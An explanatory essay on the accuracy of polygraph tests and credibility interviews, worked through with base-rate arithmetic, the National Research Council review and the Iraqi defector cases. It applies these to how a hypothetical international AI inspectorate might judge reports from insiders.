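# Polygraph tests and credibility interviews for defectors and informants, and their use by an international AI inspectorate

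## Insider sources and how the accuracy of a lie test is measured

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then reads the recordings for signs of lying. Police forces use it on suspects. Intelligence agencies use it on their own staff and on insider sources, meaning defectors, informants and whistleblowers who report on an organisation or state they have inside access to. Credibility interviews have the same aim but don't use a polygraph. The interviewer plans the questions, and sometimes when to reveal evidence, so that liars and truth-tellers answer differently.

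Police and national agencies can usually interview a source in person. An international inspectorate that checked whether states and companies keep an agreement on AI often could not, and it might not even know the source's name. No such inspectorate exists, but researchers have begun to design one, and their designs include a role for insiders.

Suppose the inspectorate receives a message through its website from someone who claims to be an engineer at a data centre. The writer says that about 20,000 AI chips there have spent six weeks training a model far larger than the agreement allows, and that the operator has declared none of this. They give no name and attach one photograph of a server hall, which could have been taken anywhere. The writer may really be an engineer there, but could also be a state intelligence officer or someone with a grudge who has never been inside a data centre.

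### Four ways for the report to be false

A source may be planted, meaning that someone else has sent or directed them to pass on false or misleading information. A state might plant a source to get inspectors to search a rival's sites. The accused state might even plant the report itself and let the inspectors disprove it, expecting that the next report will be less readily believed.

Or the writer is a fabricator, who has invented or embellished the story for private reasons such as money, asylum or a cause.

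A source can be honestly mistaken. An engineer may see a data hall running at full load and infer a training run when the chips are answering customers' requests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how states could check one another's compliance, points out that general-purpose hardware can do many different things. A person can therefore walk past the racks for months without knowing what they compute. Even an engineer who knows that a training run is under way may not know whether the operator holds a licence for it.

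The last case is a real insider who adds one false claim. The run is real and the engineer worked on it, but the engineer also claims in the message that a minister approved it, because the engineer fears that nobody will act on the true story alone.

A lie test examines whether a person believes what they are saying. Whether the statement is true and whether the person had access to the facts are separate questions, and any of the three can hold without the others. An engineer may sincerely report something that is false. A fabricator who guesses that a company is cheating may lie about having seen it and still be right that it happened. A colleague from another department may sincerely repeat an accurate rumour without access to any evidence for it.

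| Explanation | Does the writer believe the report? | Access to the facts | Result of a lie test that never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted source | Usually not | Often real, sometimes staged | Fail, if the source knows the report is false |
| Fabricator | No | Often slight | Fail |
| Honest mistake | Yes | Real but partial | Pass |
| True insider with one false claim | Except on one point | Real | Depends on which questions the examiner asks |

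The entry for planted sources has a condition because a state can deceive its own messenger. If it suspects an employee of talking to inspectors, it can leave a forged document on that employee's desk. The employee then passes on the forgery in good faith, and no test of sincerity will find anything wrong. With a true insider, the inspectorate may make the opposite mistake and throw out a correct report of a violation because a test caught the lie about the minister.

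### What AI verification proposals expect of insiders

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers among ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. It groups them with satellite images and customs records as sources that other states can use without the suspected state's consent. It suggests that governments encourage insiders with anonymous channels, legal support and payment for verified information. Its precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awards whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Such sums would also tempt people to invent stories, which is a good reason to pay only after verification. But the inspectorate has to decide whether to act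 on a report before anyone has verified it.

A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. Its *Article X* describes individuals as "a key source of information" for the agency the treaty would create, and it would require states to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to people who, in good faith, bring credible information about a violation. An engineer who is honestly mistaken can qualify if the information is credible, but someone who fabricates it cannot, because they are not acting in good faith. Credible information also permits a challenge inspection, which is a search of a suspected site at short notice. A majority of the agency's executive council must approve the inspection, and the host state must then open the site within 24 hours.

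The article does not say how anyone would establish that information is credible. This matters because it caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one state unless the council votes to change the number. A state with a secret site could therefore gain by feeding the agency convincing reports about harmless sites, which would use up inspections.

Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about insiders in general. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview anyone in a designated group, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can interview declared nuclear staff during its inspections. They think interviews across an organisation could give inspectors fairly high certainty when little is at stake. When a state's security is at stake, the state would keep witnesses of a violation away from the interviewers, staff the project with loyal people, or threaten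 those who might talk and their families. A clause obliging staff to tell the truth would not change that. States would also resist broad interviews because their staff know secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

They do sketch a stronger scheme, in which every member of a group that is certain to know about compliance would travel regularly to a neutral facility and could speak there without fear of retaliation. To protect other secrets, each person might give as little as a single yes or no, and the facility would pool the answers before either side saw them. This would protect the insider well, but nearly every method of judging credibility would be unusable because an interviewer would have no account to question. They think a state could still evade this scheme by hiding the violation from the group, and they assume that whistleblower systems can help in settings such as academic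 research in open societies but not in militaries or secret government projects.

Both papers focus mainly on insiders who stay silent. Wasil and colleagues list two techniques for evading whistleblowing, secrecy and keeping the organisation small, and both lead to too few reports. Neither paper contains much about an inspectorate that receives plenty of reports and cannot tell which to believe.

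### How well people do without any method

An inspector who reads the engineer's message, or talks to the engineer on a video call, relies at first on ordinary judgement. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents on how well people tell lies from truths this way. In a typical experiment, some people lie or tell the truth, and others watch or listen to them briefly and judge which they did. The judges do not know the speakers and have no training or equipment. Usually half of the statements are lies, so someone guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The 24,483 judges were right 54 per cent of the time on average. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because people tend to believe others.

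The same analysis found that people who were motivated to be believed came across as deceptive. An engineer who risks prison to report a violation has a very strong wish to be believed, and so may come across that way too. Experience does not seem to help the person judging, since people who assess credibility for a living did no better than others.

Eye contact seems to have little to do with whom people judge to be lying, even though they often name it as a sign. Asked how to spot a liar, people in 51 of 58 countries most often named avoidance of eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. These surveys seem to support the popular explanation that people fail to catch liars because they look for the wrong signs. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested this explanation by comparing how speakers came across with judges' actual verdicts, whatever the judges believed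 about their own reasoning. Verdicts of lying correlated only weakly with eye contact (−0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one), and more strongly with seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49).

They then split the judges' accuracy, which comes to a correlation of 0.21 between verdict and truth, into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first factor measures how well observable behaviour predicts lying. The second measures how well behaviour predicts the judges' verdicts, and the third measures how closely the pattern that judges follow matches the pattern that liars show. The third is almost perfect, at 0.93, so judges are mostly using the right signs, but the signs are faint. Even if the second and third factors rose to 1, accuracy would only reach 0.36. Hartwig and Bond derived the 0.93 from the other numbers by assuming that the errors left over in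 the two predictions are unrelated. Without that assumption, they put it between 0.73 and 0.86, and the faintness of the signs still limits accuracy most.

Teaching inspectors a better list of signs should therefore help little, while a method that makes liars and truth-tellers behave more differently should help more. *I Told You So!* (2026), an experiment with 246 people, is consistent with the first prediction. Participants listed the signs they thought gave a lie away, then judged true and false autobiographical statements. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs were better at recognising the true statements, but not the false ones.

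### The measures, and why "90% accurate" is incomplete

The terms used to measure a lie test's accuracy come from medicine and, before that, from radar. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, explains them. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive people whom the test classifies as deceptive. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom it wrongly classifies as deceptive. The unaided judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a false positive rate of 0.39.

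Most tests produce a score, and the shares of liars caught and honest people cleared depend on the score at which somebody decides a person fails. In an example from the National Research Council, a test with a suspicious threshold catches 88 per cent of liars but also fails half of the honest people. With a friendly threshold, the same test fails only 12 per cent of the honest people but catches only half of the liars. With a threshold in the middle, it correctly classifies 72.5 per cent of each group. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision about how many honest people to wrongly suspect in order to catch one more liar.

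To compare tests without choosing a threshold, statisticians plot each test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the accuracy index or A, is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen deceptive person a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truthful one. An A of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The test in the example has an A of 0.8.

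Somebody who calls a test "90% accurate" may mean that it has an A of 0.90, that it has a sensitivity of 0.90, or that 90 per cent of its verdicts were right. The last meaning is the most common and the least useful, because it depends on the base rate, which is the share of the people tested who are deceptive. With no change in their skill, Bond and DePaulo's judges would score about 60 per cent if nine statements in ten were true and about 48 per cent if nine in ten were lies. The 54 per cent is partly a product of the even mix of truths and lies that experimenters like to use. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data and discusses the implications of that design choice. If 10 per cent of reports were deceptive, an inspector who believed every report would be right 90 per cent of the time without detecting any deception.

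Examiners can also improve their accuracy rate by setting hard cases aside as inconclusive. In nine sets of results from the US Department of Defense's polygraph institute, the share of tests without a verdict ranged from zero to 50 per cent. An examiner who sets aside half of the cases and is right on 90 per cent of the rest has answered correctly in 45 per cent of all cases.

For a single source, the most useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is from a deceptive person than from a truthful one. For a failed test, this ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. People judging without aids achieve a ratio of about 1.2.

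### A worked example

Suppose the inspectorate receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them from deceptive sources, and every source takes a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.16. These illustrative numbers match a hypothetical test with an A of 0.90. The National Research Council judged that the research does not justify expecting the polygraph to be that accurate.

The test catches 80 of the 100 deceptive sources. It also fails 144 of the 900 honest ones, or 16 per cent. So 224 sources fail, and only 80 of them, or 36 per cent, are deceptive. A source who fails is still more likely to be honest than deceptive. Of the 776 who pass, 20 are deceptive, or 2.6 per cent.

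These results change with the share of sources who lie and the share of liars the test catches. If half of the 1,000 reports are deceptive, the same test fails 400 deceptive and 80 honest sources, so 83 per cent of those who fail are deceptive. A pass becomes much less reassuring, because 19 per cent of those who pass are lying. If the base rate stays at 10 per cent but the test catches only 40 per cent of the liars, 184 sources fail, of whom 22 per cent are deceptive. Among those who pass, 7.4 per cent are deceptive. The lower detection rate might apply to planted sources whose service has trained them to pass.

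| Deceptive reports per 1,000 | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Sources who fail | Deceptive among those who fail | Deceptive among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 224 | 36% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 480 | 83% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 184 | 22% | 7.4% |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers with less work, provided that one thinks in odds. The rule is:

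odds of deception after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

With 100 deceptive sources and 900 honest ones, the odds that a given source is deceptive are 1 to 9 before the test. Deceptive sources fail at a rate of 0.80 and honest ones at 0.16, so a fail multiplies the odds by 5, to 5 to 9, or a 36 per cent chance of deception. A pass multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.84, or about 0.24, which lowers them to roughly 1 to 38. If the odds before the test were even, a fail would raise them to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. The test gives only the multiplying factor, so the odds before the test have to be estimated some other way.

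Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the inspectorate sets the hypothetical test to catch only half of the liars, the false positive rate drops to 3.4 per cent. Among 1,000 reports, 100 of them deceptive, about 31 honest people then fail instead of 144, but 50 liars pass instead of 20. Of those who fail, 62 per cent are now lying. No threshold makes up for a very low base rate of deception. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees and the original threshold, the National Research Council calculates that 1,606 people fail, of whom 8 are spies.

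A second test multiplies the odds again. Two failed tests with a ratio of 5 each would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 25 to 9, or 74 per cent, as long as the tests err independently. Harack and colleagues set the same condition for using several verification mechanisms together. It is hard to meet with human sources. An honest engineer may fail both tests out of fear, and a service that prepares a planted source for one test will prepare the source for the other.

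"Deceptive" in these calculations means that the source is lying. The honestly mistaken engineers count among the honest 900, and most of them pass. So 2.6 per cent of the sources who pass are liars, but the share whose reports are false could be far higher.

Nobody knows the base rate of lying among AI insiders, because there is no inspectorate and so no record of which reports proved true or false. An inspectorate would learn the answer only for the reports it managed to check, which would hardly be a random sample. Its own rules would also affect the rate. Rewards and asylum would attract fabricators along with honest witnesses, and a state could raise the share of planted sources by sending more. If the base rate is between 10 and 50 per cent, the engineer in the example who fails the test has a 36 to 83 per cent chance of lying, and the one who passes has a 2.6 to 19 per cent chance.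 Those ranges already assume that the test catches four liars in five.

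## The comparison question polygraph and the evidence on its accuracy

A polygraph examination's accuracy depends heavily on the questions, because the instrument only records bodily reactions and an examiner has to work out what caused them. The most common format, the comparison question test (CQT), compares a person's reactions to questions about the matter at issue with their reactions to other uncomfortable questions.

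### How an examiner runs the test

Bands around the chest and abdomen record breathing, a cuff records blood pressure and heart rate, and electrodes on the fingers record the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating. Examiners call the resulting record a chart, and they claim only that it shows lies indirectly. As the National Research Council explains, they believe that a deceptive answer causes a reaction, such as fear of being caught, which changes the measurements.

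The examination begins with an interview that lasts 30 minutes to two hours, sometimes longer. The examiner asks about the person's health and goes through the test questions so that they both understand the wording the same way. The examiner may also try to convince the person that the polygraph will catch any lie. In one demonstration that the National Research Council describes, the person picks a number between three and seven and then, while connected to the instrument, denies having picked each number in turn. The examiner then points to the reaction that accompanied the lie. Some examiners use trickery to make sure the demonstration works.

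*Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (Heo and Hwang, 2025) describes the test as ten to twelve yes-or-no questions that take about five minutes. Relevant questions are about the matter at issue. For the engineer who reported an undeclared training run, one might be "Did you invent any part of what you told us about the training run?" Comparison questions are about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?" The examiner also mixes in neutral questions, such as "Is today Friday?"

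In the probable-lie version of the test, the examiner words the instructions so that people answer no to comparison questions, such as whether they have ever lied to someone who trusted them. Almost everybody has, so the "no" is probably a lie, and even someone who thinks it is true may feel unsure. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the person to lie, for example by denying that they told any lies in the first 20 years of their life. This version is easier to standardise because it depends less on the examiner's skill.

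An honest engineer can answer the relevant question truthfully, so in theory they should worry more about the comparison question and react more strongly to it. A fabricator should react more strongly to the relevant question, because their lie there is more serious. The older relevant-irrelevant test used only neutral questions for comparison, such as what day of the week it is. Even an honest person is likely to react more to an accusation than to a neutral question, and comparison questions are supposed to correct for that.

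To score the chart, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a neighbouring comparison question, separately for each bodily measure. A common scale has seven points, from −3 to +3. The score is positive if the comparison question produced the stronger reaction, negative if the relevant question did, and zero if there is no clear difference. With three relevant questions, three measures and three runs through the list, the examiner has 27 scores to add up. Suppose a total of +6 or more counts as truthful and −6 or less as deceptive. If an engineer's total is +2, the result is inconclusive, and the examiner may talk through the questions with the engineer and run the test again.

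An agency's handling of inconclusive results can matter as much as the scoring. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) defends the CQT but criticises how the FBI uses it. An FBI supervisor testified in a criminal case that the bureau cares a great deal about missing guilty people and hardly at all about failing innocent ones, and that it treats inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated from government data that under this policy only 17 per cent of the innocent people the FBI tests would avoid an interrogation.

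### Why an honest person might fail

No known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie. The National Research Council accepts that fear of being judged deceptive affects the measurements, but honest people can feel that fear too. Comparison questions control for general nervousness, since someone who is tense throughout will react to every question, but not for fear about the accusation itself. If the engineer fails the question about inventing the training run, the inspectorate may drop the case and leave them to face their employer and their government alone. A question about whether they once lied to a friend carries no comparable risk. The engineer may therefore react most to the relevant question even when telling the truth, as a fabricator would.

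Truthful people who expect others to distrust them may react as examiners expect liars to. The National Research Council cites research suggesting this about members of stigmatised groups and people whom others already believe guilty. Few studies have tested this directly with the polygraph, and their results are inconsistent. In one set of 1,141 training examinations, for which no full research report exists, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people. A later study of 375 examinations found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups.

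Honts and colleagues reply that the test does not depend on fear, since it separates liars from truth-tellers even in experiments where participants have nothing to gain or lose. They favour theories in which the reaction reflects attention or mental effort. On these theories, liars focus on the relevant questions because those threaten them, while honest people focus on the comparison questions. Higher stakes would then increase the difference between the two groups. Honts and colleagues also compare the test to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for a century without fully understanding how it works.

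The experiments without stakes suggest that the test can work without fear, but they cannot rule out that fear makes it less accurate. A theory based on attention has the same problem, because an honest engineer whose safety depends on one question has every reason to focus on it. The National Research Council considered both possibilities and concluded that it could not decide between them on theoretical grounds. Only one of the laboratory studies it reviewed had stakes that would matter to participants outside the examination room, and that study was too small to be useful.

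### The 2003 review

The National Research Council reviewed the polygraph after a spy scare at the US Department of Energy. In 1998, US officials found intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A polygraph programme established in 1999 required tests for about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions, and in 2000 it grew to cover several thousand more. The council's committee had to judge how valid and reliable such tests are, particularly for screening staff.

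The National Research Council committee found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy. To meet its minimum standards, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently of the test, and include both guilty and innocent people. It also had to report enough data to calculate accuracy and have the charts scored by someone who did not know who was guilty. Experiments had to assign people to the guilty and innocent groups properly. Only 57 studies met these standards and had usable data. The committee judged that most of those still fell short of the quality that the main US science funders usually require.

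The National Research Council committee did not combine the studies into a single estimate because they differed so much. It reported medians and the range of the middle half. The laboratory studies supplied 52 datasets with 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers, and typically about a mock crime. Their median accuracy index (A) was 0.86, and the middle half ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. These figures include 13 datasets from the concealed information test, which looks for recognition of hidden details rather than for lying. The 37 datasets from the comparison question test alone had a median of 0.85. Seven datasets from real cases, covering 582 tests, had a median of 0.89.

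An A of 0.85 is far better than guessing, but results differed widely between studies. When the threshold was set so that about 10 per cent of honest people failed, the test caught between 43 and 100 per cent of liars, depending on the study. When about 30 per cent of honest people failed, it caught between 64 and 100 per cent. These differences were too large to be due to chance alone, and the committee could not explain them by the studies' size, quality, date or funding.

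This variation would matter more to an inspectorate than the median. Suppose one source in ten is lying and 10 per cent of honest sources fail. If the test catches 43 per cent of liars, a source who fails has a 32 per cent chance of being deceptive. A source who passes has a 6.6 per cent chance, hardly lower than the 10 per cent before the test. If the test catches every liar, those chances are 53 per cent and zero. An inspectorate would not know in advance which of these studies its own examinations resembled.

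### Why accuracy in real cases is probably lower

The National Research Council committee thought that all of these figures were probably too high for ordinary use. New medical tests seldom do as well in general practice as in the trials that introduced them, because the trials use clear-cut cases, well-maintained equipment and expert staff. Laboratory studies of the polygraph have the same advantages. Everyone knows exactly what the mock crime was, and the test takes place soon afterwards. The engineer might take a test months after the events, with an examiner of ordinary skill.

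In real cases, the main difficulty is finding out who lied. Researchers often rely on confessions, but an examiner who sees a failed test is likely to press for one. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67 per cent. Police press the suspects who fail, and 60 of them (30 per cent) confess, compared with 10 (10 per cent) of those who pass. If researchers count only these 70 confirmed cases, they will report a sensitivity of 86 per cent. At the same confession rates, they would report a true sensitivity of 80 per cent as 92 per cent.

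In the extreme case, police interrogate only people who fail, and only a confession establishes guilt. Every confirmed liar has then failed the test, so the measured sensitivity is 100 per cent even if the examiner decided the results by tossing a coin. The psychologist William Iacono published a similar thought experiment in 1991. Honts and Thurber object in *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019) that he seems to have worked backwards from the desired conclusion. That may be true of his particular assumptions, but the National Research Council's arithmetic requires only that failed tests lead to confessions more often than passed tests do, which is one of the reasons police use the polygraph.

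Errors against honest people can drop out of the data in the same way. An innocent suspect who fails the test and does not confess may never be cleared, so the case never enters a study. Having someone who doesn't know the case rescore the charts does not solve this, because confessions have already determined which charts are available. Rescoring also does not undo any influence the original examiner's suspicions had on the interview and the person's reactions.

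Better field research is possible in principle. The National Research Council suggests an experiment in which some examiners unknowingly work from the chart of a different person, who hears the same questions in another room. If those examiners did as well as the rest, the bodily measurements would be adding nothing to the interview. The council's committee found no controlled experiments on real polygraph examinations.

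The National Research Council concluded that the comparison question test and similar tests about a specific event can separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", among people who are like those in the studies and not trained to beat the test. It thought the evidence was too weak to estimate how far the published accuracy figures exceed the real ones.

### Screening with general questions

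Screening is harder than investigating a single event. The National Research Council gives results at a suspicious and a friendly threshold for an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, assuming an A of 0.90.

| Threshold | Employees who fail | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Friendly | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

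At the suspicious threshold, investigators must investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy they find. The friendly threshold reduces this to about 20. It also classifies more than 99.5 per cent of all employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee considered neither result acceptable for the Energy Department. It advised that if agencies screen staff with the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never to a decision about someone's job.

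The low base rate would cause this problem for any imperfect test, but the polygraph is probably also less accurate in screening. An examiner who does not know of any particular offence has to ask something like "Have you ever given classified information to an unauthorised person?" This is nearly as vague as a comparison question, so there is less reason for liars and honest people to differ in which of the two they react to more strongly. People may also be unsure what the truthful answer is. One employee may remember an indiscreet remark at a conference and worry about it, while another who made the same remark does not think it counts. The National Research Council adds that examiners who expect almost everyone to be innocent may conduct the test differently.

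There is little direct evidence on screening. In a 1989 experiment, examiners using general questions missed 66 per cent of the guilty participants. A study of the Energy Department's own screening test reported an A of 0.90, with about 85 per cent of liars caught and 22 per cent of honest people failed. However, the examiners further questioned honest participants who failed and removed some whose reactions had an explanation other than deception, which made the false positive rate look lower than it was. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove liars who failed.

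The only study of real screening whose results could be checked covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its A was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results the committee collected. The study used the older relevant-irrelevant format, which examiners scored by overall impression, so it provides little evidence about the CQT's accuracy.

In several screening experiments, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which answer was the lie. The National Research Council warns that an examiner may then press the person about the wrong question. A spy might satisfy the examiner by confessing to a minor breach of the rules.

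### The dispute since 2003

Fifteen years later, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, two psychologists who have long criticised the CQT, reviewed the newer research in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection with the Comparison Question Technique* (2019). They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the 2003 findings still stood. They accepted that the test does better than chance but held that nobody knows its error rate. They also accused its supporters of misrepresenting the National Research Council's review as evidence that the test is at least 90 per cent accurate.

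Honts, Thurber and Handler reached a much more favourable conclusion two years later. They gathered 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions, and 43 per cent of the datasets had appeared too late for the 2003 review. Unlike the National Research Council, they included weak studies to examine what made results better or worse. They measured the correlation between the truth about each person and the outcome of the test, counting an inconclusive result as less bad than an error. The average correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. They convert this to an A of 0.91.

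This is fairly close to the medians of 0.85 and 0.89 that the National Research Council reported. The two sides mostly disagree about whether such figures apply to real suspects, and the argument depends largely on the field studies, which had an average correlation of 0.76, against 0.64 for the experiments. Honts and colleagues take this as evidence that the test works at least as well when people have something to lose, and that experiments, if anything, underestimate its accuracy. But the bias from confessions would also produce a higher correlation in the field studies.

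The meta-analysis cannot separate the two explanations. Average correlations rose from 0.61 in studies with no incentive to 0.65 with some incentive and 0.76 with real consequences, but nearly all the studies with real consequences were field studies. In experiments alone, where confessions cannot distort the results, the difference between some incentive and none was not statistically significant. The claim that higher stakes improve the test therefore rests mainly on field studies, whose accuracy figures are disputed.

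Field studies usually rely on confessions, but in two of them examiners instead tested pairs of people whose accounts contradicted each other, so that one of the two had to be lying. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, about as high as in other field studies or higher. This is Honts and colleagues' best evidence against the charge of bias, but it comes from only two studies, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar dispute the method.

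Honts and colleagues leave out the possibility of a shared bias when they ask readers to choose between believing that the CQT is imperfect but useful and believing that 42 peer-reviewed field studies were published because journals were dishonest or incompetent. If most of the studies establish guilt in the same way, they can all have the same bias even if everyone involved was honest and careful. Honts and colleagues themselves call the methods of the field studies "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant".

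The dispute, however, matters less than one might expect for judging a single source. Honts and colleagues took 11 studies from the middle of their results as a typical sample. Examiners were right about 91.6 per cent of deceptive people and 78.9 per cent of truthful ones, leaving out inconclusive results, so about one in five truthful people who received a verdict failed. Results were inconclusive for 10 per cent of deceptive people and 18.3 per cent of truthful ones. When these are included, 82 per cent of deceptive people and 17 per cent of truthful ones failed, which gives a failed test a likelihood ratio of about 4.8.

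That is close to the ratio of 5 in the hypothetical test. If one source in ten is lying, a source who fails has about a 35 per cent chance of lying, and one who passes has about a 1.3 per cent chance. So even on the defenders' figures, an inspectorate with that base rate would be wrong about most of the sources it rejected. A pass would be useful if the figures held for real sources, but critics doubt the test's accuracy in the field, and a trained planted source would try to pass.

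Several people on both sides have professional interests in the outcome. Honts and Handler disclose in their 2021 paper with Thurber that they are licensed polygraph examiners who carry out examinations and testify as expert witnesses. Handler also edits the American Polygraph Association's journal and works at Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology. Thurber declares no conflict. The critics also have long-standing positions to defend. Iacono co-wrote "the case against polygraph tests" for a legal reference work in 1997, and Ben-Shakhar has published research on the rival concealed information test.

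Research funding raises a similar concern. US agencies that rely on the polygraph paid for most of the studies, and the Defense Department's polygraph institute trained examiners and sponsored research on whether their methods worked. The National Research Council heard reports that agencies had suppressed findings and removed researchers, but did not investigate them. It found little difference in results between funding sources.

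### Computer scoring and other recent work

Newer research has focused more on scoring charts by computer than on the bias in field studies. Heo and Hwang had volunteers in South Korea either steal a ring from an office desk or just clean the desk. All of them then denied the theft in a CQT. A neural network trained on 78 people's recordings was right about 97 per cent of the time. However, the researchers seem to have split the 702 question sets, nine from each person, at random between training and testing. The network had therefore probably been trained on other recordings from the same people it was tested on, and it might do much worse with strangers. The stakes were also low, since participants could lose only part of their payment.

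Training on real examinations would avoid the artificial setting, but the examiners do not know for certain who lied. Another group trained software on recordings of 2,094 screening tests, treating the examiners' conclusions as the correct answers. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, object that such software can only learn to agree with examiners. Its developers had a reviewer check the conclusions and changed 30 that seemed wrong, but the reviewer did not know who had lied either. If examiners tend to fail honest people who are frightened, the software will learn to do the same.

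The recent study *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* used the concealed information test in its polygraph examinations, so it provides no evidence on the CQT's accuracy. Iacono (2024), in *Psychology and the Lie Detector Industry*, argues that fifty years of research have not significantly improved lie-detection practice, and that concern about the CQT's false positive rate persists. Iacono attributes the lack of change largely to government support for the polygraph.

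### Which kind of test an insider's allegation resembles

The engineer's allegation is about one training run at one data centre over six weeks, so an examiner could ask specific questions, such as "Did you see the training run yourself?" or "Did you make up the number of chips?" This is more like a criminal investigation than screening thousands of employees, so the better-supported accuracy figures for tests about a specific event are a better guide. Deception is also probably much more common among unsolicited reports than in the National Research Council's example, which has one spy per thousand employees.

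The resemblance is only partial. In a typical study of the CQT, everyone agrees that a theft took place, and the examiner tests someone suspected of it. The inspectorate would be testing the accuser, without knowing whether the reported event happened. An innocent suspect may have no connection with the theft, but an honest engineer has been worrying about the training run for months and has taken a serious risk by reporting it, so a strong reaction to any mention of it would be unsurprising.

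Broad wording could also turn a specific test back into a general one. If the examiner asks whether everything in the report is true, the engineer who invented the minister's approval should fail, even though the training run is real. Separate questions about the run, the chips and the minister would be better in principle, but examiners would then have to identify which answer was false, and in the screening experiments they often could not.

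A planted source may describe the site and the hardware accurately, so questions about them will not reveal much. The inspectorate needs to know whether someone sent the source. The examiner has no known meeting, date or handler to ask about, so a question such as "Did anyone tell you to make this report?" is less specific than it sounds. An honest engineer whose spouse or lawyer urged them to come forward may not know how to answer it. Asking whether the source has ever worked for an intelligence service or is loyal to a foreign government is screening, the use for which the evidence for the polygraph is weakest.

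## Defectors and recruited agents on the polygraph

The CIA has given polygraph tests to foreign agents since the early 1950s. Sullivan (2017), who was a CIA examiner from 1968 to 1999, describes the programme in *CIA and the Polygraph*. Examiners check whether recruited agents are genuine and whether their information is accurate. They also test defectors and "walk-ins", who arrive unannounced and offer information. These people resemble an inspectorate's sources much more than the students and crime suspects in most polygraph research do. But intelligence agencies seldom publish results, and most of the publicly known cases came to light because something went wrong.

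### Two Iraqi defectors

In February 2002, Mohammad Harith, an Iraqi major, told the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had put him forward. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*, a former CIA director called the Pentagon about him, and two DIA officers met the group's leader the same day. This route bypassed the CIA, which had distrusted the group for years.

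After several meetings, the DIA officer who debriefed Harith thought some of his information seemed accurate, but that much of it "appeared embellished" and that someone had coached him. Harith also passed a DIA polygraph test about the information in his report. The DIA's first report on him mentioned the pass but left out the debriefer's doubts.

By May 2002 the DIA had changed its mind and sent other agencies a fabrication notice, a warning that a source may have invented information. Harith's claim still appeared in US intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons that October, and President Bush repeated it in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The director of the CIA later admitted that analysts had missed the notice. Parry (2015), in *America's Chalabi Legacy*, adds that the DIA never repudiated the specific reports based on Harith's debriefings. After the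 invasion, US forces found no evidence of a mobile biological weapons programme.

Harith may have passed for any of several reasons. DIA officials suspected that someone had trained him to beat the polygraph. They also learned from the examiner that the test had not fully covered some areas, so he may have been answering truthfully about the accurate parts of his story. Or the test may have missed a lie, as it does with some liars even in the laboratory. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. However, the test was about specific claims, which is the use of the polygraph that research supports best.

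An intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that the CIA accepted Harith because he had passed the polygraph and because his information seemed consistent with other intelligence (reprinted by the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org in *Iraqi Fabricator Passed Polygraph*). Much of that other intelligence came from a defector code-named Curve Ball, whose account of mobile weapons plants also turned out to be false. The two false accounts seemed to confirm each other, and Harith's pass made his look as if somebody had checked it. Analysts had little chance to allow for the exile group's motives, because they generally did not know that much of the information came from defectors linked to groups promoting an invasion (Jehl, 2004, *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures*).

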